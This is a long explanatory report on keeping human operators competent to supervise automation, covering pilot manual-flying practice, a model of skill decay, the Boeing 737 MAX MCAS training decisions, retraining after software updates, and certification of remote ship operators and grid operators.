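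Pilots fly by hand for only a small part of the average flight, usually take-off and landing. The FAA recommends that airlines encourage them to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. Pilots should also practise with different parts of the automation switched off, for example with the automatic throttle on but no flight director. The captain should decide when this is sensible, given the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. Airlines should make special arrangements for long-haul crews with relief pilots, because some of those pilots rarely handle the controls.

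The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. That is reasonable given the current evidence, because studies have linked recent practice to better handling but none has established how many hours a pilot needs. But an airline that encourages manual flying without a quota or a count could see no change in what its pilots do.

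The FAA wants airlines to add unexpected scenarios to simulator training, because familiar exercises such as a single-engine approach may not show a pilot's real skill. One suggestion is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, the automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control. Exercises should also run to their natural end. If the trim system, which holds the nose up or down, starts moving on its own, the pilots should diagnose the fault, work through the checklists and land the damaged aircraft, because stopping once they regain control leaves out most of the work. This advice is consistent with Landman's results and with the finding that pilots lose cognitive skills faster than manual ones.

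For monitoring, the FAA recommends that pilots "mentally fly" the aircraft while the autopilot is on, and recheck which automatic mode is active after every change and every distraction. It also recommends that they learn rules of thumb for judging whether a computed figure is plausible. The FAA cites an industry sample in which pilots did not notice 44% of errors in entering data or using the automation. When the monitoring pilot notices a deviation, the FAA wants that pilot to call it out, then suggest a correction, and take the controls if the other pilot does not respond to two challenges.

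Some of the advice is to change pilots' tasks rather than their training. One airline had required a pilot to make an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when new instructions from air traffic control were likely. It dropped the rule after realising that the announcement took one pilot's attention away from the flight at a critical point. Complacency comes largely from competition between tasks, so removing a task may do more good than more training in paying attention.

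The FAA lists the circular as active. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effect, and making one would be difficult without a baseline. Gan and Gan recount that the FAA had already encouraged manual flying in 2013. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Airlines' flight data could partly show this, because recorders can show when the autopilot is off.

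### Why better automation can leave a weaker backup

Even an employer who understands all of this may let its people's skills decline, and Gan and Gan explain why that can be the cheapest policy. They model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. The checker occasionally stops working, and the people then have to find errors alone.

The model treats human skill and the automated checker as separate sources of evidence that add up. It measures how well the two together can tell faulty work from sound work by the index d′, where

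d′² = 0.25 + K + G.

The 0.25 stands for what untrained people can detect, K for the skill that training and practice add, and G for the checker's contribution, which is zero when the checker is not working. If people wrongly reject 5% of sound work, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. Suppose that K is 0.48 and the organisation pays to raise it by one unit. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), detection rises by about ten percentage points, from 53% to 64%. With a strong one (G = 16), it rises by 0.2 points, from 99.3% to 99.5%. The same unit of skill raises detection by about 16 points when the checker is out of action, but the checker is out of action only some of the time.

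In the model, staff lose 15% of their skill each period, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. The organisation foresees this loss and bears the full cost of every missed error. The table shows what happens if it chooses the cheapest policy overall and the checker then fails after a long period of normal work.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
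|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker gives up routine practice entirely. When the checker fails, the staff detect little more than the 12.6% of errors that untrained people would. But because the checker works 80% of the time, the organisation misses fewer errors in the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. Giving up practice is reasonable by the ordinary standard of cost and benefit.

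The answer changes if a regulator cares about the worst moment. The regulator could require the organisation always to be able to detect at least half of the errors without its checker. This would cost nothing extra with the weak or intermediate checker, and about 15% more with the strong one. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has a stronger reason to neglect its operators' skills. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

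The direction of the result follows mathematically from the assumptions, but Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace. A "period" could be a week or a year. The most important assumption is that skill becomes less valuable as the checker improves. In the model, this holds whenever people are allowed to wrongly reject more than about 2.3% of sound work. With a stricter limit, it can fail if the checker is weak. It could also fail in practice if a good tool makes expert judgement more useful by directing experts to the difficult cases.

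The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working. It leaves out automation bias and the silent failures that people find hardest to notice, so real organisations could do worse than the table suggests. They could also do better because, unlike an operator who has to land an aircraft, they could suspend the work until the checker returns or tolerate more false alarms for a while. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted 20% false alarms instead of 5%, its staff would detect 51% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%, without any extra training.

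### Do the gains reach real work?

None of the training experiments here measured people's performance on the job. Landman's pilots were tested in the same simulator they had trained in, and the students supervised the same imaginary spacecraft throughout. Some encouraging evidence comes from medicine, where a 2011 meta-analysis cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. Gan and Gan add that exercises may not reproduce the variety of cases people meet in routine work.

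Skills practised in a simulator may not transfer to harder conditions. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised stalls in a simulator, but under easier conditions than those they faced in flight.

Airlines mostly do not measure how well simulator training transfers to flight. In Halldale's *Beyond the Simulator*, a trade-press article from November 2026, Gilad Scherpf of Lufthansa Group says the usual measures are completion rates, pass scores and simulator hours, which are easy to verify and are also the basis for billing. He would rather observe pilots anonymously on ordinary flights and track outcomes such as unstable approaches. Edward Sproul of CAE, which sells simulators and training, favours combining instructors' assessments with such observations and safety reports. He concedes that observation is expensive, that reports depend on people being willing to file them, and that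 instructors have to grade consistently. Both proposals come from people in the industry, and the article gives no results showing that pilots who do well in the simulator do better in the air.

To test directly whether a checking tool erodes skill and whether extra training prevents the loss, Gan and Gan propose introducing the tool to teams in random order, giving extra training to a random subset, and testing every team at intervals without the tool. The tests would have to be large. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of a team's d′² is about 0.8, while the loss they would want to detect in one period is about 0.37. A single annual exercise with a handful of faults could not detect a decline of that size, so an operating organisation that relies on one may not know that its operators are losing skill.

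## What must operators know about the software, and when does an update require retraining?

Even an operator who keeps in practice can be surprised by software behavior they did not know about. Their training may have omitted it, or an update may have suddenly introduced it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the pilots were trying to counteract flight-control software that Boeing had kept out of the aircraft's manual.

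### What operators need to know

Operators need what psychologists call a mental model, a working picture of how the machine behaves. It need not include the code, but it must let them predict what the software will do next, notice when it does something else, and stop it. Operators must therefore know what the software is designed to achieve, which sensors and settings it relies on, its modes and the limits of each, and what happens when an input is wrong or a part fails. They also need to know how to disconnect the software and what they will then have to do by hand.

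Much of the trouble operators have with software comes from its modes. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. This requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes, so designers as well as trainers can prevent mode errors. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves, and predicting what comes next. A label on the display helps only with identifying the mode.

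Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied these problems in the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along a programmed route and height. They asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe occasions when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command from the pilot. Most often, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent, the airspeed had drifted out of its permitted range, and the software had switched modes to protect the aircraft. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply.

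In another case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not change the cruise altitude they had entered in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The software was working as designed, but the pilots did not know that the start of the descent depended on the cruise altitude they had entered.

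Some pilots did not know how to get out of a mode. One crew was close to landing when a controller told them to hold their altitude and turn left. They tried two other modes, but neither replaced the approach mode, and they finally switched off all the automatic flight systems. Trescott's *Automation Surprises*, a 2026 article for pilots, also stresses knowing how to undo errors.

The survey cannot show how common such surprises are, because pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply. But Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the same aircraft and saw the same difficulties late in training. The crews quickly learned the standard procedures, but a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off could still have trouble applying that knowledge to an abandoned one. To find this weakness, an examiner has to change the situation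 and ask what the software will do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest official account of how Boeing and the FAA decided on pilot training for the MAX. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is prosecutorial, but it draws on Boeing's internal emails and interviews with the programme's managers.

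Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, this made the nose tend to rise further. It also made the control column feel too light in a manoeuvre that the FAA requires in testing. Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A pilot's mental model of it could have been short:

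| What a pilot needs to know | The answer for MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Lower the nose at a high angle of attack |
| Input it relies on | One of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors |
| When it works | In manual flight with the wing flaps up |
| How it fails | If the sensor reads too high, it pushes the nose down again and again, amid other alerts |
| How to stop it | Cut power to the stabiliser motor, then adjust the stabiliser by hand |

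In June 2013, Boeing employees recorded in minutes that there could be a "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function, so they agreed to call it an addition to an existing system when talking to outsiders. On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and with more power. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company delete MCAS from the flight crew manual, arguing that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of it until after the first crash.

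Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS, by name and as a new system. That is partly true, since a 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines had two slides on MCAS. But a review by several countries' aviation authorities found that the information had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups of staff, which made its implications hard to see.

The FAA grades the training that pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft from Level A, which they can complete by reading, to Level E, which amounts to qualifying on a new type. Boeing designed the MAX to need no more than Level B, a course on a computer. In 2011 it had promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous 737 interchangeably. The committee's staff estimated that Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, though that figure seems to include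 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Simulators were also scarce. American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots. Training them in pairs, in two-hour sessions, would take seven months with the simulator running 20 hours a day.

In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided. In May 2015, FAA officials objected internally and named six systems that might require more training, but MCAS was not among them. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally accepted Level B. It estimated that the approved course took about two hours.

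Boeing's managers told the committee's staff that the aim was safety, because a pilot may fly both versions on the same day and should not have to remember which one they are in. This is a reasonable argument for making the two aircraft behave alike, but it does not justify failing to tell pilots about a difference that remains.

Boeing's safety analysis nevertheless assumed that a pilot would treat an unwanted MCAS activation like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the tail motor will not stop, and would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing test pilot took about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", meaning that the aircraft would probably be lost. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, and the committee's staff found no sign that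 it ever told the FAA about it.

The same documents rated the failure one step less severe on condition of "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". Pilots trained for an ordinary runaway stabiliser, but not to recognise one caused by MCAS. Boeing was counting on pilots to respond to the failure while removing information that would have helped them do so.

The test was also too easy, because Boeing had not simulated the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In a real failure, a pilot might have to pick out the stabiliser problem from among warnings about airspeed, altitude and an approaching stall. The NTSB added that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on multiple alerts.

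### Two crashes and a change of policy

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees off. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely. The following morning, a different crew with no extra pilot took off in the same aircraft and crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

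About a week later, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for dealing with unwanted nose-down movement of the stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November. Pilots could now learn about it, but they had not practised dealing with it. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators reported that the pilots had used the switch that cut power to the stabiliser motor but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

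Regulators grounded the aircraft. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. That September, Good Morning America reported that authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union were reviewing the proposed course in London. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to act only once each time the angle rose too high, and never to push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. Pilots had to complete ground training and a simulator session before flying the MAX. In the simulator they saw MCAS activate, dealt with a runaway stabiliser, turned the trim wheel by hand at different speeds, and handled a false angle-of-attack reading on take-off.

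Better training alone might not have saved either flight. The first Lion Air crew to face an MCAS failure survived without knowing the software existed, and the Ethiopian crew could have known about it and still crashed. The design was the larger fault, because a single bad sensor could make the software act repeatedly. But an honest decision about training could have exposed that flaw. To write a simulator exercise for an MCAS failure, someone would have had to put an ordinary crew through one, with all its alerts, and measure how long they took to respond.

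### Changed behaviour as the trigger

The MAX cockpit looked much like the old one, and pilots moved the same controls, but the tail could now move by itself, repeatedly, while they were flying by hand. Retraining should therefore depend on whether the system's behaviour has changed in a way that affects what the operator must do. The appearance of the controls and the number of changed lines of code are poor guides.

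An operating organisation can check this by going through the operator's tasks with the old and new versions side by side. Does the same input still produce the same result? Can the software now act when it previously waited? Does each alert, or the absence of one, still mean the same thing? Do operators still disconnect the software in the same way, and do they still have as much time to act? If any of these things has changed, somebody has to decide what operators need to learn.

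Operators who had to attend a course for every update would soon stop paying attention, so the amount of training should depend on what they must do with what they learn. A notice is enough for a renamed menu. If an update changes how operators must respond, and the safety analysis relies on that response being quick, they should practise it in a simulator before they use the new version.

Even a minor difference between software versions can matter when people are busy. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots sent in 54 reports of trouble entering data, many because a format that worked in one aircraft did not work in another. Some of these problems contributed to aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. Putting the same version in every aircraft was probably the better remedy.

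Small changes also add up. A company that compares each of ten updates only with the one before may judge every one too small to mention, even though together they have changed the operator's job. It should compare each new version with the one on which the operator last trained. If a regulator has accepted light training because of how a system behaves, that decision should lapse when the behaviour changes. On the MAX, the FAA kept relying on a description that the redesign had made out of date.

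### How different industries handle change

Training rules differ in what sets them off and in who makes the decision.

| Setting | What leads to training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | A regulator compares a new version with the one pilots already fly | The regulator, using the manufacturer's information |
| US plants handling highly hazardous chemicals | A change in equipment, technology or procedures, except a like-for-like replacement | The employer, before restarting the process |
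| US reactors | Design and procedure changes, which the requalification programme must cover | The plant's owner, under a programme the regulator approves |
| Cars updated over the air under UN rules | No training; the manufacturer must tell the user what has changed | The manufacturer |

Aviation has the strongest safeguard on paper, because a public authority must rule before pilots fly passengers in the new version. But the authority can judge only the differences it knows about. The chemical-plant rule applies throughout the plant's life and covers maintenance workers as well as operators. Its weak point is that it exempts like-for-like replacements. A new controller of the same model may have newer software and behave differently, so a manager who checks only the part number could miss the change.

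Another US workplace rule covers lockout and tagout, the procedures for isolating a machine from its energy supply before someone works on it. Davies (2026), in *When Automation Changes the Job, Who Is Still Qualified to Do It?*, notes that employers must retrain workers when a machine or process presents a new hazard, or when an inspection shows that workers are not following the procedure. Aviation and nuclear regulators could apply the second trigger to software. If operators start making the same unexpected error after an update, that is evidence that their job has changed, even if the engineers thought nothing important had changed.

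Drivers have the least protection. A car can install new software overnight and behave differently the next morning. The UN rules require the manufacturer to explain changes to the car's functions, but nobody checks that the owner has read the explanation, and someone who borrows the car may never see it. A manufacturer that cannot train drivers should either avoid updates that require them to respond differently, or have the car explain the change while parked and keep the new function off until the driver has shown that they understand it.

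### Components whose behaviour nobody can list

MCAS followed rules that Boeing could have printed on a page. A machine-learned component, such as a program that recognises pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from examples, and its developers cannot list what it will do in every situation. Operators can still learn where its developers tested it and how often it failed in each condition, for instance at night or in heavy rain. They can also study real failures, especially ones in which the program reported high confidence, and learn which evidence to check before accepting its output.

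Engineers often surround a learned component with conventional software that limits what it can do. For example, a learned program may choose a vehicle's speed while a conventional one enforces a maximum. Operators should know these limits thoroughly, because they hold even when the learned component behaves strangely. Instructors should also tell operators that the list of known failures is incomplete. No course can teach an operator to predict the component's output in conditions that nobody has tested, even if safety depends on it.

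Updates are also harder to judge, since developers can change the component's behaviour by training it on new data, without altering the rest of the program. An update can reduce the total number of errors while introducing new ones. Suppose the old version is wrong in 50 of 1,000 typical cases, and an experienced operator has learned to spot all 50. The new version is wrong in only 30, but the old version got 20 of those right. If the operator still checks only where the old version failed, they will miss those 20 errors. The developer should therefore report which kinds of case the new version handles worse, as well as the overall score, and trainers should build exercises around those cases.

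### The people who maintain and configure the software

The Lion Air pilots depended on the work of people they never met. A repair company in Florida had refurbished the faulty sensor and approved it for service, and the installation test in Denpasar did not reveal the fault. After the flight on which the off-duty pilot helped, the captain reported a problem, but the maintenance log did not mention that a stall warning had been active throughout the flight or that the crew had cut power to the stabiliser motor. The mechanics who read the log therefore had less reason to suspect the sensor.

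The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software fault, the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. More than 80% of the aircraft lacked that display. According to the committee's staff, Boeing missed the fault in a 2015 test, discovered it in 2017 and put off the repair until 2020. A manual that Boeing gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described a working alert. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety. Even so, pilots who trusted the manual would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed.

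Air traffic control has a formal qualification for the engineers and technicians who keep running the radar, radio and flight-data systems that controllers depend on. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, these air traffic safety electronics personnel are authorised to operate and maintain the equipment, take it out of service and put it back. They complete basic training, qualify in a field such as surveillance or data processing, and then obtain a rating for the particular system they will work on. Continuing training covers refreshers, emergencies and modifications to the equipment, so an upgrade can lead to retraining for the engineers as well as the controllers. The organisation that provides the air traffic service must assess their competence and authorise them, but the EU does not require each of them to hold a licence.

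The rating for a particular system matters because general knowledge may not be enough to recover it. On 28 August 2023, Britain's flight-planning computer shut down after receiving a flight plan it could not process. An independent review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority found that a full restart could not be done remotely, and the engineer needed for it was on call away from the site and took about an hour and a half to arrive. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Davies describes the same weakness in factories, where a shift may have three people who can run a robot cell but only one who can recover it after a fault. Davies recommends recording what each person has shown they can do, then checking that every shift has the skills it needs.

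The European scheme does not cover programmers at the supplier who write the code but never operate the equipment or return it to service, even though they can change what every controller sees. Regulators have to control this work mainly by approving the software and the company that produces it. They should also require the company to tell the operating organisation how each new version behaves differently, because without that information even well-qualified maintainers cannot warn the operators.

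## What should a certificate for supervising automation test?

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a defined standard under stated conditions. An examiner can see much of a manual operator's job in an hour, but someone supervising reliable software may do nothing visible in that time, so the examiner learns little about how well they would notice and handle a failure. Shipping regulators are now writing certificates for this work almost from scratch, as some vessels sail without crews and people in control rooms ashore take over the watch.

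### Britain's certificate for remote operators

Britain has so far approved training for remote operators project by project. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) offers a general certificate instead. The scheme is a pilot for unmanned vessels under 24 metres long and under 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The agency says it may make the certificate compulsory later.

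The certificate has two levels. An operator at the operational level can keep a navigational watch from the control centre. An operator at the management level can also direct the centre's work, for example by assigning tasks, approving voyage plans and coordinating emergency responses. An approved course leads to the operational certificate. Candidates then work as remote operators, complete tasks in a training record book and obtain testimonials from their master and company. A further course leads to the management certificate.

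Candidates at both levels must already hold a commercial seagoing certificate. For the operational level, this can be an officer's certificate under STCW (the international convention on the training and certification of seafarers), a British workboat qualification or a deck officer's certificate from the fishing industry. The seagoing certificate still determines which vessels the operator may control and in which waters. Before starting work, operators must also train on their employer's procedures, control centre and vessels.

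The approved training provider issues the remote certificate, which states how many hours of a named course the holder has completed. The certificate's value therefore depends on what the course requires people to do.

### What the competency tables ask for

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* list the abilities that courses must cover. These examples come from the operational level. A "safe state" is a condition the vessel can enter when something goes wrong.

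| Subject | What the candidate must do | How an assessor judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening in automation | Explain the responsibility to intervene | Candidate recognises when intervention is required |
| Weak data link | Monitor the link and assess the effect on the vessel | Candidate recognises the problem and follows the procedure |
| Too little bandwidth | Confirm that there is enough for the planned work | Candidate stops the job when the vessel needs more than is safely available |
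| Moving control between workstations | Give and take control | Candidate follows the procedure and nobody loses control of the vessel |
| Doubtful sensors | Explain how sensor information affects perception | Candidate recognises unreliable information and does not act on too little |
| Safe state | Put the vessel into a safe state | Candidate follows the procedure |
| Manual override | Explain what it does | Candidate identifies situations that require it |

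The subjects are well chosen. Among other things, candidates must correct the vessel's reported position for delays in the data, and know how to record a software version and return to an earlier one. A traditional deck officer's examination would have had little reason to cover these.

The assessment is much weaker. For every item in the table, an assessor may use evidence from one or more of four sources: an approved course, simulator training, practical training or an examination. Read literally, this means a candidate could prove the ability to put a vessel into a safe state by answering exam questions about how to do so. For the manual override, the candidate only has to explain what it does and identify when to use it. The criteria also contain no numbers, such as how many failures a candidate must recognise or how quickly, and do not specify whether the candidate may know that a failure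 is coming. The agency could still settle these points when it approves individual courses.

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's separate tables for the management level require candidates to act when an automated system has exceeded safe limits, and to prepare their team for losing control of the vessel during a transfer between workstations or centres. For the matching item at the operational level, candidates need only recognise that the automation needs help. This division works if the person on watch can put the vessel into a safe state before calling a senior colleague, but it is risky if the vessel has to wait for that colleague to arrive and understand the situation.

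*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and finds that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. Assessors should insist on a practical test of both.

### Keeping the certificate valid

To keep the remote certificate, an operator must work at least 400 hours over at least 50 days within five years, and take a refresher course. Someone who has left the industry and falls short can apply for re-certification with 300 hours over 40 days in the previous five years, and must then pass an assessment of selected parts of the training.

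By comparison, an American reactor operator who works the minimum of seven eight-hour shifts each quarter accumulates 1,120 hours in five years. The reactor rule also spreads the work evenly. Under the British rule, a remote operator could work 50 eight-hour days in the first ten weeks, do no remote work for more than four years, and still have enough hours. Tatel and Ackerman found that people typically lose half their training gains in far less time than that.

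The British rule, like the reactor rule, counts time on duty, however little the operator does. The agency has not yet designed the logbook in which operators will record their service. If the logbook listed each takeover, each failure noticed and each drill, an assessor could see how much practice the operator got in those hours.

### What Europe and the IMO have proposed

*Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, proposes a more demanding scheme for operators of maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). Jung and colleagues based it on interviews, workshops, observations on board, and an analysis of the tasks on a small container feeder, a ferry and a bulk carrier. The scheme has a basic course of 15 weeks followed by 15 weeks of training on the job, and an advanced course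 of 15 weeks followed by eight weeks on the job. It covers engineers and system administrators as well as navigators. They present it as a basis for discussion, because too little is yet known about what the work will demand.

*CMOROC Appendix E* (2023) contains competence tables for ships of 30 metres or more, and these put more weight on takeovers than the British tables do. A navigator must be able to take manual control from automated systems "in all situations", and a senior navigator must be able to "get quickly into the loop" and adapt to the vessel concerned. But the study's list of roles assigns monitoring to the navigator and direct control to the senior navigator. If a centre followed that list strictly, many takeovers would include a handover between two people, and a test of either person alone would leave out the time the handover takes.

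The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version. The IMO's safety committee thought 2036 might be more realistic but left the date unchanged for now, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the committee will next start planning, at its December 2026 meeting, a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code.

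Under the code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), crew and remote operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without risk to the task. No examination could establish that a person will always be able and prepared. The code also provides that operators should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they take control. Only the ship's designers and the operating organisation can supply that time and information, so a certificate can cover at most half of the requirement.

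The code leaves the operator's qualifications to each country. Infomarine reports that national authorities "may" consider STCW standards for jobs in a remote centre, although STCW applies to seafarers on board ships. The IMO has been reviewing the whole STCW convention since the early 2020s, but it does not seem to have adopted an international standard for people who control a ship from land.

### Must a remote operator have been a seafarer?

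The British agency and the European study both require a seagoing qualification. Jung and colleagues concluded that STCW qualifications are "fully necessary (with very few exceptions)" for monitoring an autonomous ship and intervening in its control.

There are good reasons for this view. A remote operator has to apply the collision regulations among ships whose crews may not follow them, and foresee how wind and current will move a vessel that responds slowly. Someone who has kept watch in fog also has some idea of what the cameras may not show. Similarly, energy companies often choose control-room operators from among field operators because they know the plant, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance on ensuring control room operator (CRO) competence* (2014).

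The European study is weaker evidence than its firm wording suggests. Jung and colleagues analysed the work seafarers now do on board and modelled their competence tables on those in the STCW code, so they were likely to find that remote operators need the same competences as seafarers. They did not compare the performance of remote operators with and without sea experience.

One argument against requiring remote operators to have served at sea is that much of a seafarer's training covers tasks on board, such as fighting fires and launching lifeboats, that a person ashore will never do. Some of a ship handler's skill also depends on feeling the deck move and hearing the engine. A screen provides neither, so that part of the skill may not carry over. The requirement also takes a long time to meet, since a deck officer's certificate for large ships normally requires at least 12 months of sea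 service within an approved training programme, or 36 months without one. If crewed ships become rarer, fewer people will have the experience, as Bainbridge feared for automated plants. Military aviation offers a partial precedent. The US Air Force has for years trained drone pilots who never qualified on its crewed combat or transport aircraft, although they do get some hours in a light aeroplane.

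Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepts watchkeeping from a remote centre as service towards renewing a seagoing certificate, which is hard to reconcile with the case for sea experience. An officer could move ashore at 30 and keep the certificate for decades without returning to sea. If seafaring skill matters to remote work and fades without practice, the rule is too lenient. The agency may think the useful part of sea experience is a lasting understanding of ships and traffic. If so, an examiner should be able to test for that understanding directly.

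The two sides disagree about whether sea time teaches something that a simulator course cannot, and an experiment could test this. Researchers would give officers and beginners of similar ability the same remote-operations course, then test both groups on unexpected failures. If 90% of officers and 60% of beginners coped with a given failure, a study with about 32 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

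Until someone tests whether operators need sea experience, a certificate's requirements should depend on what the operator has to do. An operator who steers a vessel through a busy strait needs a ship handler's judgement, and requiring a seagoing certificate is a cautious way to ensure it. For a small survey boat in a closed area, where the operator only has to be able to stop the boat, a regulator could admit people without sea experience if they pass the same practical test as everyone else. Admitting them would also produce evidence about whether sea experience matters, which both sides lack.

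### How grid operators qualify

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, requires organisations to staff their real-time control desks with operators it has certified. Candidates qualify by passing a knowledge exam and do not need to have worked on power lines. The credential lasts three years, and holders renew it through continuing education. For the broadest credential, the programme has long required 200 hours over the three years, including at least 30 hours of simulation. A separate standard requires employers to list the tasks that reliability depends on and verify, at least once, that each operator can perform them.

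The national examination therefore tests general knowledge, while the employer checks whether a person can do the work at a particular desk. This avoids the shipping dispute, because nobody has to accept earlier experience in place of ability. But "at least once" is a weak requirement for a skill that fades, and hours of continuing education measure attendance more than ability.

A 2024 NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treated such software as an aid to operators, who would remain responsible for decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, similarly describes software that gives operators recommendations so that they can decide faster at critical moments. NERC does not seem to have changed its certification in response. Automation bias is a serious risk at critical moments because the operator has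 little time to check the recommendation, and a knowledge exam will not show which operators accept bad advice under pressure.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, are trying to measure more of what operators do. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes their work in the laboratory's simulated control room. In an earlier project with four utilities, a trainer questioned operators at intervals during an exercise. The questions covered perception (what has changed?), comprehension (what state is the power system in, and what is most urgent?) and projection (what will happen as the day goes on?). The trainer rated the answers from 1 for incomplete situation awareness to 5 for complete awareness.

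The researchers found that the operators were already planning what to do, as well as being aware of what was happening. For example, they weighed whether to cut off some customers while bringing up more generation. A test that covers only awareness would miss this planning.

Asking an operator what has changed also has a drawback as a test of monitoring, because it alerts the operator that something may have changed. A single rater's five-point score depends on that rater's standards, so a licensing test would need at least two assessors and a check on how often they agree.

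In their current work, the researchers plan to record which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. If TP is the number of ideal steps the operator took, FP the number of extra steps and FN the number of missed steps, then

content accuracy = TP/(TP + FP + FN).

Order accuracy is L/K, where K is the number of steps the two sequences share and L is the largest number of those steps that appear in the same relative order in both.

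Suppose the ideal sequence after a generator trips is to check the alarm summary, the network diagram, generation, voltage and power flow. The operator opens the alarm summary, generation, the network diagram and a weather page. Three steps match, one is extra and two are missing, so content accuracy is 3/6, or 50%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so order accuracy is 67%.

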